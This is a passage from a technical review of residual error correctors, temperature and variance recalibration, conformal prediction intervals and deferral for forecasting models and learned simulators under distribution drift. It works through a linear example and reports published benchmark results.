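The factors worked less consistently for the models that Singh trained himself and tested on unseen recordings. Pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right. But when he checked each combination of factor, recording and horizon separately, only 72 of 180 were calibrated. In the pooled figure, intervals that were too wide in some cases had offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

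The release does not identify the model's training data, so the model may have trained on the same ten recordings Singh used to test it. This could make its uncertainty look better than it would on new data. For Singh's own models, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps was about a third lower on training recordings than on unseen ones. Like the training comparison, these tests cover only one robot and one gait. Singh did not train a controller, so the experiments do not measure whether a spread of the wrong size makes the robot walk worse.

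## Separate residual correctors

A residual corrector is a second model that predicts the error of a fixed predictor, so that the error can be subtracted. Let $f$ be the fixed predictor. The corrector $c$ receives the input $x$ and the output $f(x)$, and developers train it on the residuals $y-f(x)$. The corrected prediction is

$$\hat y=f(x)+\beta\,c\big(x,f(x)\big),$$

where the correction strength $\beta$ lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction).

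Meteorologists were using this idea long before neural networks became common. In 1972, Glahn and Lowry described model output statistics, a method that regresses observations on the output of a numerical weather model (Fujimoto and Nishi, 2026, *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction*). Suppose a model's forecast for a grid cell is usually 3 degrees too warm for a station in a valley. A regression on past forecasts learns this offset without changing the model's physics. In ordinary linear regression, predicting the error from the forecast gives the same result as predicting the observation from the forecast. The results differ once the regression penalises large coefficients, because the penalty pulls the error regression towards leaving the forecast unchanged.

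The main reasons for keeping the corrector separate are practical. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of large pretrained forecasting models often give users the forecasts but not the weights. A forecasting model in a regulated or safety-critical system is also expensive to revalidate after any change. A corrector needs only recorded inputs, outputs and outcomes, so it works without access to the predictor's internals. It is usually far smaller than the predictor, and removing it restores the original predictions exactly.

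### The linear example with a corrector

Suppose engineers collect readings with noise of variance 0.25, together with the true targets. The clean predictor outputs $2w$, and its residual is $e-2u$. Regressing this residual on the reading gives the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e-2u,\;x+u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x+u)}=\frac{-0.5}{1.25}=-0.4 .$$

The corrector outputs $-0.4w$, and the corrected prediction is $1.6w$. The error variance on noisy readings falls from 1.25 to 1.05, exactly as it would after retraining on noisy readings. On clean readings, the error variance rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The corrector could do better than retraining only if it received information that the predictor cannot accept, such as a second, independent reading of the same input.

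A partial correction is often a good compromise. At strength $\beta$, the error variance is $1.25-0.4\beta+0.2\beta^2$ on noisy readings and $0.25+0.16\beta^2$ on clean ones. A strength of 0.3 therefore gives 51% of the full correction's reduction in error variance on noisy readings, but only 9% of its increase on clean ones. If clean and noisy readings are equally common, the best strength is 0.56, which gives the compromise slope of 1.78 found earlier.

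### UEC-STD: learning from held-out rollouts

*Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces UEC-STD (universal error corrector with seasonal-trend decomposition), a corrector for errors that accumulate in rollouts. The forecasters it corrects read the last 96 values of a series and predict the next 96 at once. For longer horizons, they take each predicted chunk as the next input.

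To motivate their corrector, they compared this rollout with forecasts that received true values at the start of every chunk. With the TimeMixer forecasting network on the ETTh1 electricity transformer data, self-generated inputs raised the error by up to 28.8%. No corrector can remove all of this increase, because some of it comes from forecasting further ahead. The rollout runs for up to 720 steps without a new observation, while a forecaster that receives true values never has to predict more than 96 steps ahead.

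The procedure for building the corrector has six steps:

1. Train the forecaster on the first 70% of the recording and freeze it.
2. Roll it out from histories in the next 10%. Its errors on its own training data would be misleadingly small.
3. For each predicted chunk, store the window before it, the forecast, and the error (true values minus forecast). After the first chunk, the window is itself self-generated.
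4. Split the forecast into a trend, which is usually a moving average over 25 steps, and a seasonal part, which is the remainder. Split the error in the same way.
5. Train a small network to predict both parts of the error from the window and the two parts of the forecast.
6. Choose $\beta$, and add $\beta$ times the sum of the two predicted errors to the forecast.

With $\Delta^{\text{t}}$ and $\Delta^{\text{s}}$ for the trend and seasonal parts of the error, and hats for the network's predictions, the loss is

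$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{\text{t}}\,\ell\big(\hat\Delta^{\text{t}},\Delta^{\text{t}}\big)+\lambda_{\text{s}}\,\ell\big(\hat\Delta^{\text{s}},\Delta^{\text{s}}\big).$$

The weights $\lambda_{\text{t}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{s}}$ set the importance of each part. The function $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few extreme errors do not dominate. The split into two parts lowered the mean squared error from 0.451 to 0.424 on ETTh1, but only from 0.545 to 0.543 on road traffic. Training the corrector took about a minute, compared with ten minutes for the forecaster.

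Whether the corrector helps can depend on how $\beta$ is chosen. Nguyen and colleagues first chose it using held-out data alone, but this gave correction strengths that were too high. They therefore mix held-out data with a sample of the forecaster's own training data, on which errors are smaller and less correction is needed. With TimesNet, another forecasting network, the error on ETTh1 was 0.472 without correction, 0.505 with $\beta$ chosen on held-out data alone, and 0.450 with $\beta$ chosen on the mixture.

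Nguyen and colleagues justify the mixture by saying that a deployed forecaster receives both familiar and unfamiliar data. The mixture also makes the correction more cautious by pulling its strength towards zero. The strengths chosen for squared error on the seven most common benchmarks were all between 0.1 and 0.5, and more than half were 0.1. The linear example shows why such small values can still be useful.

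### Gains by data set and forecaster

On those seven benchmarks, UEC-STD lowered the mean squared error by 2.3% on average and the mean absolute error by 0.9%. The average reduction in squared error ranged from 0.7% on electricity consumption to 4.2% on ETTm2, another set of transformer data. On three other series, the average reduction was 10%, mainly because of a large gain on daily US births. The table gives reductions in mean squared error for four forecasters, calculated from the published averages over horizons of 96 to 720 steps.

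| Data | TimeMixer | TimesNet | TimeXer | TimeBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Weather | 3% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| US births | 17% | 31% | 23% | 12% |
| River flow | 2% | 11% | 10% | 1% |
| Sunspots | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Gains of around 1% are hard to tell from chance, because most of the figures come from a single run. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test three times for TimeMixer on ETTh1. The mean squared error fell from 0.4357 to 0.4273, with a standard deviation of 0.0029 across the corrected runs, while the mean absolute error was 0.4343 both with and without correction. The 28.8% rise was also for TimeMixer on ETTh1, so the corrector reversed only a small part of it.

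Correction made some forecasts worse. The squared error rose by about 8% for TimeMixer on exchange rates, by 4% for the forecaster iTransformer on ETTm1, and by 3% for TimeMixer on influenza cases. When TimeBridge used the longer input windows that suit it best, correction left its results unchanged or slightly worse on four of the seven benchmarks. Other types of corrector were much riskier. One built from boosted decision trees roughly doubled the average error on the births data, although the same type did better than UEC-STD on ETTm1.

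The corrector learns from data that the forecaster did not train on, so the gain might come simply from using more data. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the forecasters on both parts of the traffic recording, and correction still improved them. In another test, they placed a second stretch of training data between the corrector's data and the test period, so that the corrector had to work on later conditions. The squared error still fell by 1% to 2%. This second test covers slow changes in the series but not noisy sensors.

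### Learning from outcomes that arrive late

A fixed corrector can become outdated, just as a fixed predictor can. If true outcomes eventually arrive, engineers can keep updating the corrector during use. There is evidence that recent errors contain information that a single input does not. Kim and colleagues found that the residuals of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, were correlated over time on all five benchmarks they examined. But a regression predicting the average residual over the horizon from summary statistics of the input window did worse than predicting a constant.

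An update has to wait until the outcome is complete. A forecast for the next 24 hours can be fully scored only after 24 hours, and by then the program has issued more forecasts with the old corrector. Experiments that use outcomes earlier can overstate the benefit of adaptation. Kim and colleagues tested PETSA, an existing adaptation method that normally learns from the first few values of an outcome as they arrive. Its gain on exchange rates was 19.9% with these early values and 3.3% when it had to wait for complete outcomes. Using early values is legitimate if an operator has them, but results obtained with them are not comparable to results that rely on complete outcomes.

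### Recursive ridge regression with a guard

Fujimoto and Nishi designed a corrector called DRiC that is small enough for a device with little memory. The forecaster predicts blocks of 24 values. DRiC represents each block by its first eight coefficients in a discrete cosine transform, which expresses a curve as a sum of waves from slow to fast. A ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) predicts the same eight coefficients for the forecast's error. Its inputs are the coefficients of the forecast, the coefficients of the latest observed block, and the last observed value.

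The program does not store past blocks. Let $\phi$ contain the regression inputs for a block and $z$ the coefficients of the error that followed. Once the true values are complete, the program updates two matrices,

$$G\leftarrow\rho\,G+\phi\phi^{\top}+(1-\rho)\lambda I,\qquad R\leftarrow\rho\,R+\phi z^{\top},$$

and the new regression coefficients are $G^{-1}R$. Here $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $I$ the identity matrix. The factor $\rho$ is slightly below 1, so that a block loses half its influence after 128 further blocks. The matrices keep the same size however long the system runs.

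An extreme block could distort these matrices for a long time because the program cannot remove it later. A guard tracks the typical size of the forecaster's errors for each variable. If the errors in a block are more than ten times that size, the program leaves the block out of the regression. It also limits each correction to ten times the typical size.

A separate rule sets the correction strength from recent results. If $g_k$ is the correction from $k$ blocks ago and $e_k$ is the forecaster's actual error on that block, the strength is

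$$\alpha=\frac{g_1\cdot e_1+\dots+g_{32}\cdot e_{32}}{g_1\cdot g_1+\dots+g_{32}\cdot g_{32}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the multiple of the last 32 corrections that would have fitted the errors best. In the linear example, with the correction $-0.4w$, the ratio averages 1 at a noise variance of 0.25. If the instrument is repaired, the errors no longer depend on the reading, the ratio falls to about 0 and the correction switches off. At a noise variance of 1.0 the ratio is 2.5, since the best slope is now 1. The limit holds the strength at 1 until the regression itself has caught up.

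Fujimoto and Nishi tested DRiC on seven data sets with three forecasters, in 126 conditions. It lowered the mean squared error by 14.6% on average, compared with 13.0% for the best competing method, ELF, which kept at least 15 times as much data in memory. ELF was more accurate on road traffic. DRiC reduced the error by 17.7% for a version of the forecaster PatchTST that does not normalise its input windows, and by 11.2% for iTransformer, which does. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting a weakness that normalisation would have removed. The experiments did not include a version of DRiC that stays fixed after an initial fit, so they do not show how much the updating contributed.

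The standard file of weather measurements contains 81 entries of −9999, a code for missing values, and the program treats them as real measurements. On this file, DRiC's mean squared error was about eight times the uncorrected forecaster's without the guard, and 7.9% below it with the guard. The guard also helped on a cleaned copy of the file, where it skipped fewer than 1% of updates but improved the error reduction by 9.6 percentage points. However, it made the correction of PatchTST on road traffic about two points less effective.

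The guard does not distinguish a brief fault from a lasting change. When the program skips a block, it does not update the typical error size either. If a sensor suddenly became so noisy that the errors stayed more than ten times larger, the program would skip every later block and stop learning. In the linear example, this would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5, far more than in any case considered here.

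### Weighting a correction against the original forecast

Kim and colleagues protect against a bad corrector by keeping the original forecast as a competitor. Their system combines three forecasts: the original one, one from a static corrector that learned from the training data, and one from an online corrector that continues to learn. The weights add up to 1 and none is negative. Whenever an outcome is complete, the program multiplies each weight by

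$$e^{-0.1\,\ell_k}$$

and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. The loss $\ell_k$ is the squared error of forecast $k$, divided by the original forecaster's mean squared error on held-out data.

In the linear example with two forecasts, $2w$ and $1.6w$, the weight on the second has the same effect as the strength $\beta$. Suppose the weights start out equal and the held-out data were clean, so the program divides squared errors by 0.25. On readings with noise of variance 0.25, the average losses are 5.0 and 4.2. After 50 outcomes, the corrected forecast, $1.6w$, has about 98% of the weight. If the readings then become clean, the average losses become 1.0 and 1.64, and the weights take about 63 more outcomes to become equal again. The protection therefore lags behind changes in the noise, in addition to the wait for each outcome.

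To avoid starting with poor weights, the program first runs the weight updates on a separate stretch of held-out data. For PatchTST on exchange rates, the online corrector alone raised the squared error by 65%. Combining the corrector with the original forecast, starting from equal weights, still raised the error by 5.8%, and the preliminary run removed this increase.

Across seven benchmarks and four forecasters, the combination of three forecasts raised the average error by at most 0.15% and lowered it by up to 11.5%. The static corrector alone never raised the average error on these benchmarks, but it lowered it by a mean of only 2.2%, compared with 4.0% for the combination.

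The differences were larger on forecasts of electricity demand. European grid operators publish a forecast for the next day, and outsiders cannot retrain the models behind it. The table shows the change in mean squared error for four of the study's seven areas, ordered from the most to the least accurate original forecast. The third column is for a corrector that was trained once on held-out data and then stayed fixed.

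| Area | Static corrector | Fixed corrector from held-out data | Online corrector | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +1.0% | +102.0% | +84.9% | −0.5% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +55.5% | +48.2% | −10.1% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −16.3% | −20.5% | −25.0% |
| Hungary | −41.1% | −55.8% | −57.5% | −57.3% |

When the original forecast is already good, a corrector can improve it only a little but can make it much worse. The combination lowered the average error in all seven areas. An operator could not have decided whether to use a corrector from the original forecast's accuracy alone. Portugal and Germany had almost equally accurate forecasts, but the online corrector improved Germany's and slightly worsened Portugal's.

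Even a much simpler corrector can help in one setting and do harm in another. Economists have long used intercept correction, which adds the average of recent errors to the next forecast. It lowered the error on the electricity forecasts by 18% on average, more than the combination's 14%, but raised it by 23% in Denmark. On the benchmarks it made every forecast worse. When Kim and colleagues added it to the combination as a fourth forecast, the average error reduction on electricity demand rose to 21%, but Denmark's error increased by 5%. The intercept correction had done well on the replayed data, so it began with 60% of the weight, which could not be corrected until outcomes arrived.

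Short histories caused a larger failure. On exchange rates with a horizon of 192 steps, only 120 held-out forecasts remained for the online corrector's initial fit. In four of five runs the replay then gave this corrector more than 96% of the weight, and the combination was 23% worse than the original forecast. A corrector that changes quickly also causes problems, because the program weights it by an earlier version's forecasts. With one such corrector added, the combination did worse on one data set than every forecast it combined.

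If all the forecasts share an error, combining them with weights that add up to 1 leaves it unchanged, just as averaging an ensemble does. Grid operators first publish a provisional figure for demand, then revise it as much as three months later. Kim and colleagues trained the correctors on provisional figures and scored them on the final ones. In Italy, where the revisions were largest, the gain of 10% became a loss of 6%, because all the correctors had learned to predict the provisional figure and so shared its difference from the final one. Learning from the final figures produced a gain of 50% in Italy, even with a delay of 30 days.

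### What correction does to the stated uncertainty

Correcting a prediction doesn't automatically correct its interval. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in the linear example, with and without correction. The wider intervals are what engineers would get by refitting the width at a noise variance of 0.25.

| Prediction and interval | Clean input | Noise variance 0.25 | Noise variance 1.0 |
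|---|---|---|---|
| $2w\pm0.98$ | 95% | 62% | 37% |
| $1.6w\pm0.98$ | 87% | 66% | 43% |
| $2w\pm2.19$ | almost 100% | 95% | 71% |
| $1.6w\pm2.01$ | 99.8% | 95% | 76% |

At a noise variance of 1.0, the corrected predictor with its refitted interval covers 76% of the targets, compared with 37% for the original predictor. Most of that gain comes from widening the interval, which gives 71% coverage even without correcting the prediction. Like the intervals of a predictor trained on noisy inputs, the refitted interval is right only at the noise level used to fit it.

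If the fixed predictor is an ensemble, its spread does not measure the error that remains after correction. Adding the same correction to every member leaves the spread unchanged. Multiplying every member's output by 0.8, which also turns $2w$ into $1.6w$, shrinks the spread by 20%. The standard deviation of the error falls by only 8% on noisy readings and rises by 28% on clean ones.

A corrector also adds its own estimation errors. Suppose the corrector in the linear example receives 49 irrelevant inputs besides the reading $w$, and engineers fit its 50 coefficients by least squares to 100 noisy examples. Errors in the coefficients add about 1.07 to the error variance, while a perfect correction would remove only 0.20. The correction therefore raises the predictor's error variance from 1.25 to about 2.12. Engineers would need more than 310 examples for this corrector to reduce the variance.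 Small held-out data sets may therefore explain part of the harm that Kim and colleagues measured.

The same example shows why engineers should set the interval from data that neither the predictor nor the corrector has used, rather than from the corrector's own training data. The corrected errors on those 100 training examples would have a variance of only about 0.53, because the coefficients have partly adapted to the scatter. A nominal 95% interval based on that variance would cover only about 67% of new targets.

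Nguyen and colleagues measured only the accuracy of corrected predictions, as did Fujimoto and Nishi. Kim and colleagues also measured coverage after correction. For electricity demand, they placed 90% intervals around the corrected forecast, with widths based on the original forecast's errors on held-out data. Coverage was 96% in Hungary, where correction had made the errors much smaller, but 82% in Germany and 68% in Portugal. Correction lowered the squared error in Germany by a quarter, but the intervals were still too narrow, probably because the errors had changed since the held-out period.

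Across all seven areas, coverage missed its target by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Intervals that adjusted their width during use, which the next section explains, reduced this error to 3.3 points. They did equally well around the uncorrected forecast, so the correction itself did not improve average coverage. However, it made the adjusted intervals about 5% narrower on average and improved the Winkler score by 7%. On the benchmarks, the Winkler score was the same or better with correction in 10 of 14 cases.

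### Feeding corrected outputs back

Kim and colleagues, like Fujimoto and Nishi, start every forecast from real observations, so a correction never changes a later input. In a rollout, the engineer must choose whether the predictor continues from its own output or from the corrected one. According to the equations for UEC-STD, the forecaster completes the whole rollout before the corrector adjusts the chunks. The corrector therefore receives the same kind of uncorrected rollout in deployment as in training, but it cannot stop errors from accumulating in the forecaster's inputs.

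Feeding the same corrections back could increase the error. For example, if $L=1$ in the recursion and the predictor is too high by 0.01 at every step, the uncorrected rollout is too high by $0.01n$ after $n$ steps. A corrector trained on such rollouts learns to subtract $0.01n$ at step $n$. The table shows the error after ten steps for this corrector and for one that has learned only the one-step error of 0.01.

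| Corrector subtracts | Applied after the rollout | Fed back at every step |
|---|---|---|
| accumulated error, $0.01n$ | 0 | −0.45 |
| one-step error, 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |

Without any correction, the error would be 0.10. Feeding back the accumulated corrections subtracts the same early errors repeatedly and raises the error to more than four times that. A corrector whose output is fed back into the rollout must therefore be trained to predict one-step errors.

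Even when trained on the right targets, a slightly inaccurate corrector leads the predictor to states that were in neither model's training data. Engineers can collect these states and refit the corrector, as DAgger does for policies, but they face the same difficulty of finding the right targets. Each new corrector also changes which states the rollout visits, so engineers have to measure errors and coverage again on rollouts that include the correction.

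## Recalibration, adaptive intervals and deferral

Recalibration uses held-out data to rescale a predictor's stated uncertainty after training. It leaves the predictions unchanged, so unlike a residual corrector, it cannot make them less accurate. How well the new scale works under drift depends on the data engineers use to set it.

### Variance and temperature scaling

For numerical predictions, variance scaling multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same factor $c$. If the errors are Gaussian, the factor that fits $n$ held-out examples best is given by

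$$c^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2 .$$

Temperature scaling does the same job for classifiers. If $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, the recalibrated probability is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the predictor's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

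In the linear example, calibrating on clean held-out data gives $c=1$, so coverage on noisy readings stays at 62%. Calibrating on held-out readings with noise of variance 0.25 gives $c=2.24$, which restores coverage to 95%. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the right temperature is 1 for clean photographs and 4 for grainy ones. But at a temperature of 4, a clean photograph with a score of 0.5 gets a confidence of 73% instead of the correct 98%.

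*Beyond Accuracy* shows that a temperature fitted on clean data can do little to improve calibration on corrupted images. For one satellite-image model under moderately severe artificial cloud, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, trace calibration failures under drift to the share of wrong predictions in the held-out data. Wrong predictions dominate the negative log-likelihood, so the best temperature depends on the ratio of wrong to right predictions, which drift usually raises. On their clean ImageNet data, a network made 0.27 wrong predictions for each right one. When they changed this ratio by selecting different images from the same collection, calibration on ordinary test images became worse.

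One remedy is to fit one temperature on clean data and another on a selection with ten wrong predictions for each right one, then combine the two. The weight on the clean calibration is the classifier's average confidence on the new, unlabelled images divided by its average confidence on clean ones. This works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. For the cat-and-dog classifier, grain lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1% but average confidence only to 95.8%, so the clean calibration would keep 98% of the weight and the classifier would remain overconfident.

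### Fitting on deliberately perturbed data

Engineers can also degrade the held-out data before fitting the temperature. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise to held-out images at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal value to chance. They then fit the temperature on all ten levels together and test it on distortions not used in fitting.

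For a VGG19 network, the expected calibration error (ECE) across rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed CIFAR-10 images was 0.323 without recalibration, 0.158 with a temperature fitted on clean images and 0.053 with one fitted on perturbed images. Fitting the temperature on perturbed rather than clean images improved calibration for nine of the eleven networks in the study. It made almost no difference for one ImageNet network and raised the error of another from 0.045 to 0.093.

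The drawback of the perturbed fit appears on clean images, where its calibration error was about as high as with no recalibration. The linear example has the same trade-off. If half the held-out readings are clean and half have noise of variance 0.25, the fitted interval is ±1.70, which covers 99.9% of the targets for clean readings and 87% for noisy ones.

Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, avoided most of this drawback on ImageNet. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature is too inflexible to suit every level of drift. A step function can adjust different confidence levels differently, but it still assigns the same corrected confidence to a clean image and a degraded one if their original confidences match.

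### Scaling by distance from the training data

Some newer methods let the correction vary with the input. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, combine the predictor's distribution $p_f$ with a fallback distribution $p_0$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\tau(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\big(1-\tau(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

The weight $\tau(x)$ falls as the input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data grows. This distance accounts for the spread of each variable and the correlations between variables. A small network learns the weight from clean held-out data and is built so that its output can only fall with distance. For numerical predictions, the default fallback is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the predictor's outputs on the training set.

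The table shows the median NLL for a numerical prediction from photographs of faces. Every method used only clean photographs for recalibration.

| Method | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.39 | 8.36 |
| Variance scaling | 0.36 | 7.63 |
| Variance scaling with a factor that grows with distance | 0.34 | 2.12 |
| TrustMix | 0.34 | 1.57 |

Using distance accounts for most of the improvement, and the fallback adds a smaller gain. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on clean images from 0.058 to 0.034 but raised it at the highest corruption severity from 0.028 to 0.101. It probably raised confidences that were too low on clean images but about right on corrupted ones. TrustMix achieved an ECE of 0.018 on clean images and 0.021 at the highest severity.

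TrustMix had slightly worse coverage than other methods on weather and ship-power data. It also depends on a link between distance and error, and the rank correlation between distance and NLL ranged from 0.08 to 0.49 across the tests. In the linear example, clean errors are equally large at every $x$, so the weight would stay near 1 for ordinary readings and coverage on noisy readings would remain about 62%.

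### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets an interval from the ranks of past errors, without assuming that they are Gaussian or that the predictor is any good. For 95% intervals, it works as follows:

1. Keep $n$ examples out of training.
2. Compute a score for each, such as the absolute error $s_i=|y_i-f(x_i)|$.
3. Let $q$ be the score with rank $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest.
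4. For a new input $x$, output the interval $f(x)\pm q$.

With 99 held-out examples, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so the interval contains the target at least 95% of the time. According to *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), coverage exceeds the intended level by at most $1/(n+1)$, which is one percentage point here.

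The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the held-out examples and the new one would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Drift breaks exchangeability because the new scores tend to be larger than the old ones. In the linear example, a large clean held-out set gives $q=0.98$, and coverage falls to 62% when the readings become noisy, as it does for the Gaussian interval.

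Even without drift, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Calibrating the clean predictor on noisy readings gives an interval of ±2.19, which covers 95% of targets overall, but 97% at a reading of 0 and 91% at a reading of 2.

### Weighting for a known covariate shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each held-out example receives the weight

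$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so inputs that have become more common count for more. For a new input $x$ and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ with

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q}w(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)\Big).$$

Suppose the heating predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts on ordinary days and 2 kilowatts on very cold days, which make up a tenth of a large held-out set. The unweighted 95% interval is about ±1.45 kilowatts. If half the days in deployment are very cold, this interval covers only 76% of the targets. Weighting each very cold day by 5 and each ordinary day by 0.56 widens the interval to ±3.29 kilowatts and restores 95% coverage.

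Coverage is again guaranteed to be at least $1-\alpha$ on average, provided that the weights are exact and the relation between input and target has not changed. Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from deployed ones, and coverage is then only approximate. If a new input is so unusual that its weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite threshold satisfies the condition, so the 95% interval is infinite. A rollout that leaves the region of the training data has this problem at every step.

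Weighting does not help with noisy readings, because noise changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well as $P(x)$. In the linear example, the clean scores have the same distribution at every input, so reweighting them doesn't change the threshold, and coverage stays at 62%. The section on simulating drift includes an instrument whose faulty readings have the same distribution as clean ones. For that instrument, every weight is 1 and coverage is 53%.

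### Adjusting the error rate during use

Gibbs and Candès drop the assumption about the type of drift in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method learns from its own misses. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the working rate used to set the interval at time $t$. Once the outcome is known, the program updates the working rate by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t),$$

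where $m_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.05 and a step of 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.031, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 0.051. One miss cancels nineteen hits, so the working rate stops drifting when 5% of the intervals miss.

The long-run share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, however the distribution changes. If the working rate starts at 0.05, the difference between the share of misses and the target after $T$ outcomes is at most $48.5/T$, which is 4.9 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.5 points after 10,000. The rule does not guarantee coverage for any single interval, and misses can cluster just after a change.

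The guarantee also allows infinite intervals. Three misses in a row take the working rate from 0.05 to −0.007, and at any rate below zero the interval includes every possible value. This happens often if the scores come only from clean data. In the linear example, the largest of 1,000 clean scores is typically about 1.7, and an interval of ±1.7 covers 87% of the targets for noisy readings. Average coverage would reach 95% only if about 60% of the intervals were infinite. Engineers can avoid this by computing the scores from recent outcomes, so that the threshold grows towards 2.19. Kim and colleagues' adaptive intervals for electricity forecasts also relied on outcomes arriving during use.

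No true values arrive during a long rollout, so the program cannot check whether its interval at step 40 missed and use the result to set the interval at step 41. If the true values arrive after the rollout ends, as they do for a weather forecast, engineers can keep a separate working rate for each horizon and update it before a later forecast.

### Conformal intervals for rollouts

Self-generated inputs do not by themselves break exchangeability. If the scores come from complete rollouts of the same predictor, the held-out rollouts contain the same kind of accumulated error as the new rollout. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* on 100-step rollouts of four simulated systems, including a turbulent fluid and a pattern-forming chemical reaction.

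Greenbury and colleagues used two kinds of learned simulator. The first was a single network, trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score, that produced an ensemble by turning different random noise into different predictions. The second used flow matching, which generates predictions by gradually transforming noise. Each simulator produced ten predictions per rollout, and the conformal score was the error of their mean divided by their standard deviation. The team used about 100 held-out rollouts to find a separate threshold for every step, grid point and variable.

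On the fluid system, the ensemble's raw 90% intervals covered 73% of the true values at the first predicted step and 37% at the last. For flow matching, coverage fell from 60% to 19%. After calibration, coverage was within six percentage points of 90% at every step for both simulators on three of the four systems. The Winkler score, which also penalises wide intervals, improved in five of these six simulator-system pairs and stayed the same in the other.

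On the chemical reaction, which was harder, calibrated coverage was 98% to 99% on the 24 main test rollouts but 89% to 92% on 48 further rollouts. Most of the further rollouts had coverage of at least 96%, but four or five, depending on the simulator, had less than 80%. An operator who runs a single rollout could therefore get much worse coverage than the average.

The number of held-out rollouts mainly affects the width of the intervals. Nine are enough to define a 90% threshold, but that threshold is just the largest of the nine scores. On three systems, the Winkler score with nine rollouts was up to twice as high as with 100, and on the chemical reaction it was 8 to 24 times as high.

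These thresholds apply to each value separately, and containing the true state at all 100 steps is a stricter requirement. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple approach, the union bound, which divides the allowed error rate among the steps. For joint coverage of 95% over 100 steps, each step needs 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 held-out rollouts. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) instead treats the whole error sequence of a rollout as one sample. If the score is the largest error in that sequence, 19 held-out rollouts are enough for a 95% bound on all steps together. Errors within a rollout may depend on one another in any way, but the rollouts must be exchangeable.

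New rollouts stop being exchangeable with the held-out ones if they start from noisier states or use different physical settings. Changing the predictor also requires new scores. Greenbury and colleagues showed that calibration can handle accumulated error, but they drew their held-out and test rollouts from the same simulator settings, so they did not test whether it can handle a change in the system.

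### Deferring unfamiliar inputs

A system can also decline to use the predictor on unfamiliar inputs. It scores how unfamiliar each input is, for example by its distance from the training data or by the disagreement within an ensemble. Inputs that score above a threshold go to a slower exact method or to a person.

Deferral helps only if the degradation shows up in the measure used to decide what to defer. In the linear example, a system that defers readings more than 1.96 from zero would defer 5% of clean readings and 8% of readings with noise of variance 0.25. The mean squared error on the noisy readings it keeps would be 1.18, only slightly below the 1.25 for all noisy readings.

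Even when drift is detected, a system may defer more cases than people can review. Suppose a clinic's specialist can review 50 of its 1,000 daily scans. If worn equipment makes 400 scans unfamiliar to the predictor, the clinic must either wait for the other 350 reviews or raise the threshold for deferral and accept predictions it had planned to check. Deferring to an exact program avoids the wait for a reviewer, but it can take more computing time than the predictor saves.

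### A neural network inside a star simulation

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, measured these drawbacks in a simulation of a collapsing star. An exact solver calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy and momentum in every grid cell at every time step, refining a guess until the equations balance. Thümmler and Kuroda trained networks on millions of recorded solver calls and replaced the solver with them. The rest of the simulation was unchanged, and each network's outputs affected its later inputs.

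After the bounce, when the collapsing core rebounds, the solver took 16.9% of the time on the processor that determined the simulation's speed. Even a network that took no time to run would therefore have made the simulation at most $1/(1-0.169)\approx1.20$ times as fast. A small network that was 5.8 times faster per call than the solver only matched its speed overall.

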